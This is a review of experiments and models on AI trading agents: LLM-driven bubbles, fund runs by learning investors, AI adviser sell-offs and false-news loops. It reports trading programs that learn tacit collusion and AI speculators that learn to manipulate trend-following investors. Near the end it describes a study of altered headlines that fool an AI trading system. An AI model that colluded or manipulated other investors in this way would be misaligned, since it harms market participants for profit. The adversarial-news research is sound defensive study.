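Saxena and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Mini dampened price swings and Gemini made them worse. The evidence about GPT-5 Mini is reasonable, because bubbles took nine periods to peak instead of seven. The evidence about Gemini is weaker, because its bubbles peaked only half a period sooner than those of six Qwen agents and also burst sooner, so the share was overpriced for less time. More importantly, neither LLM prevented any bubbles, as every market with five Qwen agents had one.

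But the forecasting task doesn't let agents sell shares, the main thing a well-informed investor could do about a bubble. An agent that is sure the price is too high can only give a lower forecast, which counts for a sixth of the average.

### Markets where agents can buy and sell

Participants trade shares in the market that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams designed for their 1988 experiments. In the best-known version, a share pays a random dividend for a fixed number of periods and is then worthless, so its value falls with each payment. If 15 dividends averaging 24 cents remain, the share is worth $3.60, and after the next payment it is worth $3.36. Later researchers suspected that bubbles arose in this market partly because the falling value confused people, and some have used a version in which the value stays the same.

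In that version, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a period. Each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 a period, with equal probability, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend is 0.7, so the fundamental value is 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout. Someone who pays 20 for a share earns an average dividend of 3.5%, less than cash would earn, and loses 6 when the market closes, so the only good reason to pay that much is the hope of selling for more. In each period, everyone submits orders at the same time and a computer sets the price at which the most shares trade. Nobody can borrow money or sell shares they don't own.

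Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this market with 19 groups of people and with 20 copies of each of six LLMs. LLMs kept the price much closer to 14 than people did, though some still strayed from it. Grok-2 produced a small boom and crash, GPT-3.5's price rose and never came down, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell below 14 before it recovered. One of three additional markets that mixed all six LLMs had a bubble, with a lower peak than people typically reached.

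A year later, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the same design with 14 LLMs and reached a more worrying conclusion, that AI traders reproduce the habits behind human bubbles. Both papers report the average squared difference between price and value. Taking the square root gives a typical distance from 14:

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
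| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Most accurate LLM | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Least accurate LLM | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 21 | Not tested |

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Ouyang and Sui's worst LLM was typically off by about half as much as the people in Henning and colleagues' study, and six of Ouyang and Sui's 14 LLMs stayed within 0.6 of fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui also counted any price above the fundamental value of 14 as a bubble episode, while Saxena and colleagues' definition required five times fundamental value, which here would mean a price of 70 for three periods. Even for Llama 3.1, the average squared error is too small for such an episode to have occurred in more than about a quarter of markets.

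The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which both teams tested, are harder to explain. Their prices were about six times further from 14 in the later study, even though Ouyang and Sui had told their agents that the asset was always worth exactly 14. The later markets ran for 20 periods instead of 30, and the prompts were worded differently, but it is not obvious why either change would matter so much. Until someone finds out, it would be unwise to call any LLM safe or prone to bubbles based on one experiment. GPT-4o Mini, for example, never formed a bubble in Saxena and colleagues' markets but was the second-worst LLM in Ouyang and Sui's.

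Newer versions often priced the share more accurately, but not always. Llama 3.3 70B priced it almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 70B had failed badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5.

### What the agents were thinking

Ouyang and Sui asked every agent for price forecasts as well as orders, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The forecasts followed recent prices. After a 10% rise in one period, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 4 percentage points, even though the share's underlying value never changed. The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors tend to. They usually placed a buy order after a high forecast, whereas many people who tell a survey that shares will go up do nothing about it.

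The agents were also 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when their shares had gained in value, a human bias called the disposition effect. Selling winners too early can cost an investor money, but it should restrain a bubble because it puts more shares on the market as the price rises.

Each agent kept notes on its plans and on what it had learned. Ouyang and Sui had another LLM score these notes for 20 ideas from the research on bubbles. When the price was above 14, agents were much more likely to write that the share was overpriced but that they could sell it to someone else for more. The notes predicted the agents' orders quite well, so they probably reflected the agents' actual reasoning, and some agents seem to have overpaid on purpose.

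### Can instructions prevent a bubble?

For each of the 20 ideas, Ouyang and Sui then wrote one instruction that encouraged it and another that discouraged it. They gave the same instruction to every agent in a market and compared the results with markets that had no added instruction, where the figure was 16.96. Their text describes the results as scores for each habit, but the baseline is identical for all 20, which makes sense only if the figures are average prices. Read that way, some of the results are:

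| Habit | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era has made old values obsolete | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following recent price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying overpriced shares to resell them | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Herding | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Loss aversion | 14.1 | 16.8 |

The most effective instruction against extrapolation removed three-quarters of the overpricing. Encouraging new-era thinking nearly tripled it. Most of the 40 instructions made no statistically clear difference, including both about herding. Encouraging loss aversion, which economists usually list among the human biases, brought the price almost exactly to 14. A very loss-averse agent won't pay 20 for something it must hand back for 14. Removing every bias from a trading agent might therefore make a market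 less stable.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents. They are right that this is easier than changing human psychology, but the instructions worked in a market where the value was constant and every agent received them. Telling an agent to rely on a known value of 14 nearly gives it the answer, and no regulator could do that for a technology company's shares. Firms would also have a reason to resist. If one firm's agent ignores the trend while the others follow it, that firm may fall behind for as long as the bubble lasts, and its managers will want to change the prompt. Under this sort of pressure, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave up on fundamental value within a few periods without being told to. A firm could also encourage its agent to follow trends without meaning any harm, since momentum trading is a common and legal strategy.

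### Learning to profit from a bubble

In these experiments, LLMs' forecasts and trading behavior caused the bubbles. Programs trained by reinforcement learning could produce mispricing in another way, because keeping the price wrong can be profitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied this in a simulated market with a few informed traders. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £10 is worth £13. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by £1, and all buyers in a round pay the round's final price. If the traders compete, each buys 100 shares, the price reaches £12 and each makes £100. If both buy only 75, the price stops at £11.50 and each makes £112.50. Human traders would need an illegal agreement to hold back reliably, because each is tempted to cheat. A trader who buys 110 shares while the other buys 75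 makes £126.50.

The researchers found that learning programs could sustain such profits without agreement, communication or intent. They describe two ways this happens. In the first, there is little random trading, so the price shows whether anyone has bought too much. The programs learn to hold back as long as the price looks right and to trade aggressively for a while if it doesn't. In the example, a cheat gains £14 once and then loses £12.50 in every round of punishment, so cheating soon stops being worthwhile.

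When there is a lot of random trading, nobody can tell from the price whether a program has cheated, but a flaw in how the programs learn can still make them trade as cautiously as a cartel. A large order sometimes loses a lot of money by bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of the value of large orders and stops placing them, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. It keeps placing small orders because their losses are smaller. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously. In slides for a 2026 European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) called the mechanism that relies on detecting cheats "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

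This kind of collusion makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative, but it doesn't create a bubble. The price in the example stops at £11.50 instead of £12 and never overshoots £13.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied bubbles in a later paper, which Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* summarises. In the paper's model, AI speculators plan ahead by considering how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. They trade alongside trend-followers, who buy after the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who want to correct the price but don't have enough money to.

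Suppose a share is worth £10 and costs £10, and orders affect its price as before. Two speculators buy 50 shares each, which moves the price to £11. Trend-followers see the rise and buy 200 shares, which moves it to £13. The speculators then sell their 100 shares at £12 and make £100 between them. Trend-followers see the price fall and sell their 200 shares, which returns it to £10. The price has risen by 30% and fallen back without any news about the company.

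Each speculator would prefer to sell first, because the first to sell would get £12.50 a share and leave the other with £12. With many speculators, competition to sell first would probably ruin the plan, so it works best with a few who have learned to sell together. The paper therefore assumes that there are few informed speculators.

Bradford De Long and colleagues had already shown in 1990 that rational human speculators could profit by buying ahead of trend-followers, and that this would destabilise prices. Dou and colleagues add that programs might learn to do this together without anyone designing or agreeing to it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the result as manipulation of trend-following investors. Their result is also the closest thing to a formal version of Hall's "Flo", the imaginary trader that learns to profit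 from turmoil.

So far, AI speculators have been reported to do this only in models and simulations. The model includes the trend-followers they need, but trend-followers also exist in real markets. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash became trend-followers when it was profitable, so a speculator of this kind might be able to exploit other AI agents as well as people.

### Why the results differ

Whether a bubble forms depends partly on the rules of the market. Prices in Hommes's market reached 15 times fundamental value because high forecasts directly produce high prices, nobody runs out of cash, and shares are never redeemed at their fundamental value. In the trading market, each agent has limited cash and knows that the share will be redeemed for 14. Those rules probably explain why the largest errors there were so much smaller.

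Whether agents can calculate the share's value matters less than one might expect. In both markets the calculation is a single division, and Ouyang and Sui gave their agents the answer. GPT-4o Mini was still typically off by three-quarters of the share's value. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the value of Hommes's share as 60 but still followed the bubble. To avoid a bubble, agents need both the correct value and a reason to expect others to trade on it.

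The type of AI also matters. Kazinnik (2026) found that Q-learning programs and LLMs differed systematically in how they decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning programs do not take prompts, so a prompt about new-era thinking would presumably not affect a bubble that they create by speculating for profit.

### What these small markets leave out

Some of the missing features would make bubbles less likely. In a real stock market, an investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. Because the final payment was certain to be 14, short sellers could have pushed the price down early. In practice, short sellers often give up before a bubble bursts, because their losses grow as the price rises and they cannot know when the rise will end.

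Experience might also reduce bubbles. In the trading market, bubbles among human traders usually shrink when the same group plays two or three times, but later research on markets like Hommes's found that experience did not eliminate them. LLM agents begin each market with no memory of the last one, unless their developers train them on records of it.

The experiments omitted other features that make real markets riskier. Buyers could not borrow, nobody had to sell in a hurry when prices fell, and there was no news. Real bubbles tend to grow around something true, such as the usefulness of railways or the internet, which makes it very hard to say how much of a price rise is justified. An agent in the experiments could calculate the asset's value by dividing 0.7 by 0.05, but it would have no such formula for a company whose profits may be ten years away. It would have to rely on opinions and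 recent prices, and Ouyang and Sui's agents made mistakes by relying on these even when they had a formula.

No real money was at stake for the agents either. Real money may not change an LLM's behaviour much, since Hansen and Lee found that the size of the stakes made little difference in their herding experiment, but it would change the behaviour of the people around the LLM. Clients often leave a fund manager who stays out of a rising market, and they would probably also leave an AI agent that correctly refused to buy.

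The newest LLMs in these studies, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are smaller versions of models from 2025. Current models are much more capable and should rarely make the mistakes Llama 3.1 made. They should also be better at predicting how everyone else will behave and profiting from it, as Gemini 3 Flash did. Hedge funds did the same during the dot-com bubble. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that the funds had invested heavily in technology shares and had cut back on many of them before those shares fell. The funds understood the bubble better than most investors, but they helped to inflate it while it lasted.

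## Can AI investors set off a run or a wave of forced selling?

The hedge funds that invested in the dot-com bubble could choose when to sell. An investor who has borrowed may have to sell after a fall even if the shares look cheap. A fund may also have to sell if its investors withdraw their money, which they may do only because they expect others to. Either kind of selling can turn a small loss into a large one, even without a bubble beforehand.

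### How selling causes more selling

Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100 and owes 80. The other 20 is its own money, so its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 5. Its lenders or its own rules require it to stay at that level. If share prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth 99 and the fund's own money shrinks to 19. Five times 19 is 95, so the fund must sell shares worth 4 and use the cash to repay debt. In general,

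sale = assets × fall × (leverage − 1)

After a 1% fall in asset prices, a fund with a leverage of 10 sells about 9% of its assets to return to that leverage, while a fund without debt, which has a leverage of 1, sells nothing.

These sales push the price down, which forces more sales. If each round of selling causes half the previous fall again, the falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they add up to 2%. If g is the fraction that repeats,

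total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

If funds like this one own £100 billion of shares between them, and selling £4 billion lowers the price by 0.5%, then g is 0.5. If they owned £160 billion, g would be 0.8 and the total fall would be 5%. At £200 billion, g reaches 1, and the selling continues until the funds run out of shares or somebody else steps in to buy. A market can therefore cope with such funds for years while they grow, and then fail abruptly. After a 1% rise, the same rule makes the fund buy shares worth 4 to get back to a leverage of 5, which can help to inflate a bubble.

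### When similar rules sold together

A fund without debt can also get into a spiral. Portfolio insurance, which many US pension funds used in the 1980s, was a formula for selling shares as they fell, to keep a portfolio above a chosen minimum value. Suppose an investor has 100 and never wants to have less than 80. A simple version of the formula puts three times the difference, or 60, into shares and keeps the other 40 in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the investor loses 6 and the difference shrinks to 14, so under the formula the investor should now hold only 42 in shares. Its shares are still worth 54, so it sells 12, a fifth of the original holding.

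By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of US shares, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI wealth advisers. If every portfolio had followed the rule in the example, a 10% fall in prices would have required sales of $12–18 billion. Prices fell by about 10% in the three trading days before Monday 19 October. That Monday, the Dow lost 22.6%, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling.

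Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland argued in 1990 that the formulas did extra damage because other investors couldn't tell mechanical selling from selling based on information. An investor who mistakes a formula's sell order for a sign of bad news will not buy, however cheap the shares are. But portfolio insurance cannot be the whole explanation, because shares also crashed that month in countries where hardly anyone used it.

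Debt probably played a larger part in the quantitative hedge funds' losses of August 2007. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggested that a lender's demand for more cash may have forced the first sale. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to trace the selling to two periods, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally supplied liquidity temporarily withdrew some of their capital. They had good reason to, since Khandani and Lo found that a simple market-making strategy would have lost money that week.

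The hedge funds had bought some shares and sold others short. To reduce their debts, they had to sell the shares they owned and buy back the ones they had borrowed, which pushed some prices down and others up. The S&P 500 ended the week higher than it began. Investors who hold the same positions can therefore cause one another heavy losses even when the overall market doesn't fall. The evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo reconstructed the funds' losses from simulated portfolios and could not see who was selling.

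### Thirty investors and one fund

A fund may also have to sell because its investors want their money back. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests how AI investors behave in this situation.

Fifty investors each own a share of a fund worth 1. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem, which means taking their money out now, and the other 20 always stay. Anyone who redeems receives 1. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to give up assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. Those who stay divide what is left after it has grown:

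payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

W is the number of investors who leave, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1.00 if 20 others leave and 0.79 if all 29 do. Each investor therefore wants to do what most of the others do. Whatever the others do, leaving is best below θ = 0.5 and staying is best above about 0.77. In between, a run can happen simply because everyone expects one.

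The researchers trained 30 Q-learning investors for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The trained investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. An investor who thought each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave would act the same way.

The researchers then added the risk of default by making θ the probability that the fund's investments paid 2 instead of nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so investors who cared only about averages should have behaved as before. But the Q-learning investors now withdrew when θ was below about 0.85, a threshold well above the point where staying is best even if everyone else leaves.

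The researchers call the cause the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Redeeming always pays 1, so the program's estimate of its value settles at 1. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the program's estimate for staying is 1.6, which is correct. Each new result counts for a tenth of the estimate, so a default, which pays nothing, cuts the estimate by 10%. Five defaults in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, which is below the value of redeeming, so the program starts to redeem. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for it to happen. Once the program redeems every time, it gets no new results from staying that could correct its estimate. It tries actions at random early in training but rarely does so later, so the mistake becomes permanent. Each investor who leaves also makes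 staying less profitable for the rest.

This is much like the learning flaw that Dou and colleagues called "artificial stupidity". In their study, the flaw made trading programs too cautious and raised their profits, but here it leaves all the investors worse off.

The size of the run depended heavily on the details. When a default still paid 0.75 and the average payoff was unchanged, investors stopped running at a θ about 20 percentage points lower. Programs that gave less weight to each new result took longer to start running. But when the researchers made the game more realistic by letting the fund run out of cash, investors ran until θ reached about 0.95. A firm could look for this flaw before letting such a program manage money, but it would be harder to find than in the game because nobody knows a real fund's true chance of default.

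### LLM investors that disagree

Anand and colleagues also ran the game with 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The copies never left a strong fund, and default risk had almost no effect on their decisions because they calculated the average payoff.

When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies left and others stayed, although all of them had received identical instructions and the researchers had set the LLM to answer with as little randomness as possible. At θ = 0.6, the copies correctly calculated that 20 others would have to leave before staying stopped being worthwhile, but they disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to see that staying was best for the group. Others left because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to leave or stay, or because they were preparing for the worst.

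*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the ECB's research bulletin, describes this unpredictability as a danger in itself. A fund would find it hard to know how much cash to keep. But a split does much less harm than a run. At θ = 0.6, everyone who stays receives about 1.13 if ten investors leave, but the 20 who always stay receive 0.75 if the other 30 all leave. The split is also some evidence that copies of one LLM need not all act alike, at least when a problem has no single right answer.

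The LLM investors became more consistent when each saw its own private estimate of θ, which could be up to 0.05 too high or too low. All 30 then reasoned that everyone would leave if their estimate fell below a certain level, and they did roughly what the theory predicts. The bulletin suggests private information as a possible remedy for the lack of coordination, but it may not make a fund safer. With the paper's numbers, the theoretical cut-off is about 0.57, so investors with very accurate estimates would all leave a fund at θ = 0.55, although each would have received 1.10 if they had all stayed. The Q-learning investors still left when they shouldn't have, and they did so more often when their estimates were less accurate.

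Fewer LLM investors left when the instructions described the same game without mentioning a fund. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback made the LLM cautious about money. They tested only one LLM, from 2025, and compared its choices with theoretical predictions instead of human choices, so the experiment cannot show whether AI investors would run more often than human ones.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

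Kohli simulated selling across a whole market in which AI agents manage money for ordinary savers. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, published in October 2026. Its agents are rule-based programs that Kohli adjusted to imitate LLMs, partly by giving their opinions the correlation of 0.48 that Ross and colleagues had measured. When one AI provider dominates, the agents' opinions together carry only as much independent information as those of about two investors.

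The agents trade 20 large US shares and hold 5% of the market in the main scenario. They favour some shares over others, but each client also has a target for the total amount in shares. Half the agents sell when the market becomes too volatile, and 30% sell half of a client's holdings after a 15% loss. They check these rules every day and trade at once. Clients also consult their agents more often after a large price move. The price effect of an order imbalance grows with the square root of the imbalance, so four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far.

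Kohli's main measure is the five-day fall caused by the agents themselves that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This tail loss was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. A supervisor would barely have noticed the agents on ordinary days, since yearly volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions and risk rules as the AI agents but reviewed each client once a month, with the reviews spread over different days. In the main scenario, the tail loss was about 1.8 times as large with AI agents as with the older adviser, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true ratio could be close to 1.

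Relying on a few AI models did not increase the tail loss. An agent usually pays for one stock by selling another, so shared opinions crowd investors into the same stocks, much as in August 2007, without making them leave the market. The risk rules drive them out by requiring agents to cut their total holdings at the same time.

Concentration did matter when only one provider made an error. A five-day misreading of the news lowered the market by up to 1.05% if it affected a provider serving 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% for one serving 10%. If every provider made the same error, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how clients were divided among them.

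### Which remedies reduced the selling?

Kohli then applied various remedies to every agent, with the same clients and the same underlying share returns each time.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% |
| Advice that depends more on the individual client | +3% to +6% |
| Random variation in each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
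| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' trading when it reaches 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| Spread orders, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. The cap limited trading on 15% of days when Kohli used it alone, but on fewer than 1% when the other two measures were also in place.

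Which remedy worked better depended on the risk rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, while spreading the orders over time cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after a large loss, spreading the orders cut it by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite. In the full simulation, the volatility rules responded mostly to real turbulence, which slower selling could not remove.

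Kohli applied each remedy to every agent, so the results give little evidence about whether firms would adopt the remedies voluntarily. If one adviser spreads its sales over five days while its competitors sell at once, its clients may get the worst prices.

### How much weight can the simulation bear?

The finding about risk rules depends partly on Kohli's decision to take the rules from research on older investment strategies and give them to a large share of the agents. Nobody has measured how many AI advisers use volatility or loss rules, or whether their settings match. The finding about concentration depends on agents disagreeing mainly about which shares to own. If LLMs often told clients to sell all their shares, shared opinions could cause market-wide selling, as they did when every provider misread the news.

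The size of the losses is uncertain too. In the main scenario, AI agents would hold roughly $3 trillion at recent US share prices, while one of the largest digital advisers has about $345 billion under advice. For what appears to be the same scenario, the paper gives a tail loss of 1.41% in one place and 1.95% in another, probably because the random draws differ. The tail loss was 0.93% when Kohli halved the assumed effect of orders on prices and 3.09% when he raised it by half. Other investors in the model absorb only 5% of the outstanding imbalance each day and never rush to buy bargains.

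The benefit of the combined remedy is more robust. It reduced the tail loss by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions. In a further test, where liquidity disappeared faster in a crisis, the remedy kept all three simulated markets stable, including one where prices collapsed without it. That collapse also casts doubt on Kohli's general conclusion that the spirals limit themselves. The conclusion depends on each extra sale doing less damage than the one before.

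In Kohli's replay of the early 2020 crash, adding AI agents that held 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. But the replay treats the actual share prices of 2020 as if they reflected only fundamentals. Funds that sell when volatility rises had already helped to push those prices down. By Kohli's own account, up to $2 trillion was under some form of volatility management. The replay therefore adds a second round of similar selling to prices that already include the first. If AI agents replaced some of the existing funds instead of adding to them, the extra fall would presumably be smaller.

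With the combined remedy, the extra fall in the 2020 replay was 2.5 percentage points, but the margin of error was just as large. In replays of 2008 and 2022, when prices fell more slowly, the agents sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point, so the total fall was no deeper.

### Fewer small shocks, faster crises?

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI will make markets calmer from day to day but crises faster and more severe. In their model, financial institutions decide whether to stay invested or run. AI helps them understand ordinary shocks, so they overreact less often. But when a shock is large enough, systems that use the same data all detect the danger at once. The first to sell will get the best price, so each has a reason to sell immediately. *AI financial crises*, a VoxEU column about this argument,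 says that stress that might once have taken days or weeks to unfold can now do so in minutes or hours.

The theory behind the ECB game shows how better information could have this effect. Suppose a fund weakens from θ = 0.60 to θ = 0.55. If investors' estimates can be wrong by up to 0.05, the share who leave rises from about 22% to 72%. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, the share jumps from zero to 100%. The LLM investors followed this pattern fairly closely when they had private estimates. Without private estimates, their decisions were split, and the share who left changed more gradually.

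The Q-learning investors fit the argument less well. When there was default risk, they ran from healthy funds, so bad learning made runs more common rather than rarer. Kohli's agents made sharp falls worse and made some losses happen sooner, as Danielsson and Uthemann would expect, but they did not make ordinary days calmer. They had little chance of doing so, because Kohli gave them no information about what shares were worth. Ross and colleagues gave their LLM traders that information, and prices stayed closer to fair value.

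None of these simulations tests whether AI would shorten a crisis from weeks to minutes. Kohli's market moves one day at a time, and the ECB game doesn't represent elapsed time. Fast runs don't require AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, many of them through online banking. Speed also depends on the type of investment. Most mutual funds deal with investors once a day, so an agent that decides within a second to sell still has to wait for that day's price, while shares and cryptocurrencies can be sold without that wait.

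The speed of a run or sell-off matters because a rescue takes time to organise. In 2020, the Federal Reserve announced some of its largest support measures on 23 March, more than a month after US shares had peaked. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks set up lending that starts automatically. This could stop a run on a sound institution within minutes, but the central bank would have to determine just as quickly whether the institution was solvent.

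## Can false information feed on itself in automated markets?

The investors in the ECB's game knew, or nearly knew, the true strength of their fund. Real investors also act on rumours, some of which are false. Usually somebody checks the story and the price goes back to where it was. A misinformation loop can last longer, because the effects of the false story look like new evidence for it.

False information could feed on itself in a market in three ways. In a price loop, a false report moves a price, and traders or journalists take the move as confirmation. In a text loop, AI systems read what other AI systems have written and repeat its mistakes. In a training loop, developers train new models on the output of old ones, and errors build up from one generation to the next. The price loop takes minutes and has occurred in a real market at least once, driven mostly by people. Researchers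 have demonstrated parts of the text loop, but they have seen the training loop only in the laboratory.

### When a price move looks like confirmation

Suppose a trader reads that a company has lost its largest customer and thinks there is a 25% chance that this is true. Then the share price drops by 5%. If the rumour were true, people who knew about it would be selling, so she would expect such a drop 90% of the time. If it were false, she would expect one only 10% of the time. The probability that the rumour is true now seems to be

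(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%

She sells, the price drops further, and the next trader sees even stronger "confirmation".

Her mistake is assuming only a 10% chance that the price would drop if the rumour were false. If other traders sold because they had read the same rumour, the price would have dropped whether or not it was true. The chance of a drop is then 90% in both cases, and her estimate stays at 25%, where it was before the price moved. A price move is evidence for a rumour only if some of the people behind the move had information besides the rumour.

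The loop breaks if enough traders realise this, if people who know the truth trade against the move, or if someone with authority denies the story. A denial is easiest when the claim is simple to check.

### Three false reports

At 1:08 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes and had recovered by 1:18, according to Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*. Reuters estimated that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, KQED (2013) reported. The AP quickly announced that the tweet was false.

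Many people blamed programs that scan the news and trade on it. *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Zarroli, 2013) quotes a trader who was almost certain of this because prices fell so fast. The Conversation described the cause as unclear, and there seems to be no public trade-by-trade reconstruction like the one for 2010. Programs probably did much of the early selling, but there is little sign of a loop. Traders had good reason to believe the AP without seeing prices fall, and the fall stopped after two minutes.

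On 22 May 2023, several Twitter accounts shared a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) said the picture had all the hallmarks of an AI-generated image, and that one of the accounts falsely claimed a link to Bloomberg News. According to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, a widely followed account posted the picture at 10:06 a.m., and US shares were down 0.26% four minutes later. Kertscher wrote for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the local fire department denied the story just before 10:30.

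The New Arab reported that the dip lasted "a few minutes", while TRT World reported at least ten and quoted an analyst who thought trading machines had picked up the story. Snopes said only that the picture may have caused the dip. That caution seems right, because a 0.3% move is unremarkable on any morning. As far as anyone knows, AI made the picture but did not trade on it.

The false report of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. US shares had been plunging since President Trump announced new tariffs five days before. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett gave a non-committal answer when a television interviewer asked about a 90-day pause, and somebody apparently misread it, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came about two hours after the interview, from an account with 800 followers. Michigan Public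 (2025), WTTW News' *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* and PolitiFact between them give the rest of the sequence:

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange as prices rise |
| About 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with over 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg, posts the claim |
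| About 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads it out |
| By 10:18 | A CNBC employee who wrongly thinks colleagues have confirmed it puts it in an on-screen banner |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters sends out the story, citing CNBC |
| By about 10:40 | The White House has denied the story and CNBC corrects it on air |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

Share prices swung 8% in about 30 minutes, according to Axios. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain.

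In this case, false information did feed on itself. Prices were rising before the large account posted anything, and CNBC later explained that it had aired the unconfirmed banner while "chasing the news of the market moves". The rising prices helped to produce the report, which then gave traders another reason to buy. The sources also relied on one another. Euronews says the Walter Bloomberg post credited Reuters, which by these timings had not yet published the story. When Reuters did publish it, it relied on CNBC, which had taken it from X. A trader who looked for three sources would have found them, but all three were repeating the same mistake.

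People misread the interview, posted the claim, read it on air and typed the banner. Programs presumably traded on the headlines, but nobody has published how much they traded. The loop could therefore have formed without automation, though automation may have sped it up. An AI agent might have helped to stop the loop, since the interview had been public for two hours and an LLM could have read a transcript in seconds.

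Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries except China, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5%. The market's reaction to the false report was therefore about the right size for the news it described, and the error was in treating the report as true.

The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) warns that investors may keep acting on stories they know are false. But in these three episodes, prices reversed quickly after a denial. All three stories were about the White House or the Pentagon, where officials could reply within minutes. A false story about a small company's largest customer might be believed for much longer, and the company might not be able to deny it without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

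Ordinary financial news gives some indirect evidence about how common the price loop is. If articles about price rises regularly led to more buying, prices should keep rising after the articles appear. *Track or Follow?* (2026) compared an AI system's readings of web news with share returns from July 2024 onwards. The readings matched returns on the day of an event but had almost no relationship with returns after that day, so much of the news seems to have described price moves that had already happened, without causing further ones. This part of the study was exploratory, and daily data would miss a loop that lasted half an hour.

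### Can a headline fool an AI trader?

The price loop starts only if somebody believes the first false report. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured what one day of altered headlines would cost an automated trading system. The system combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news and traded ten large US shares in a 14-month simulation using past prices. Without interference, it gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

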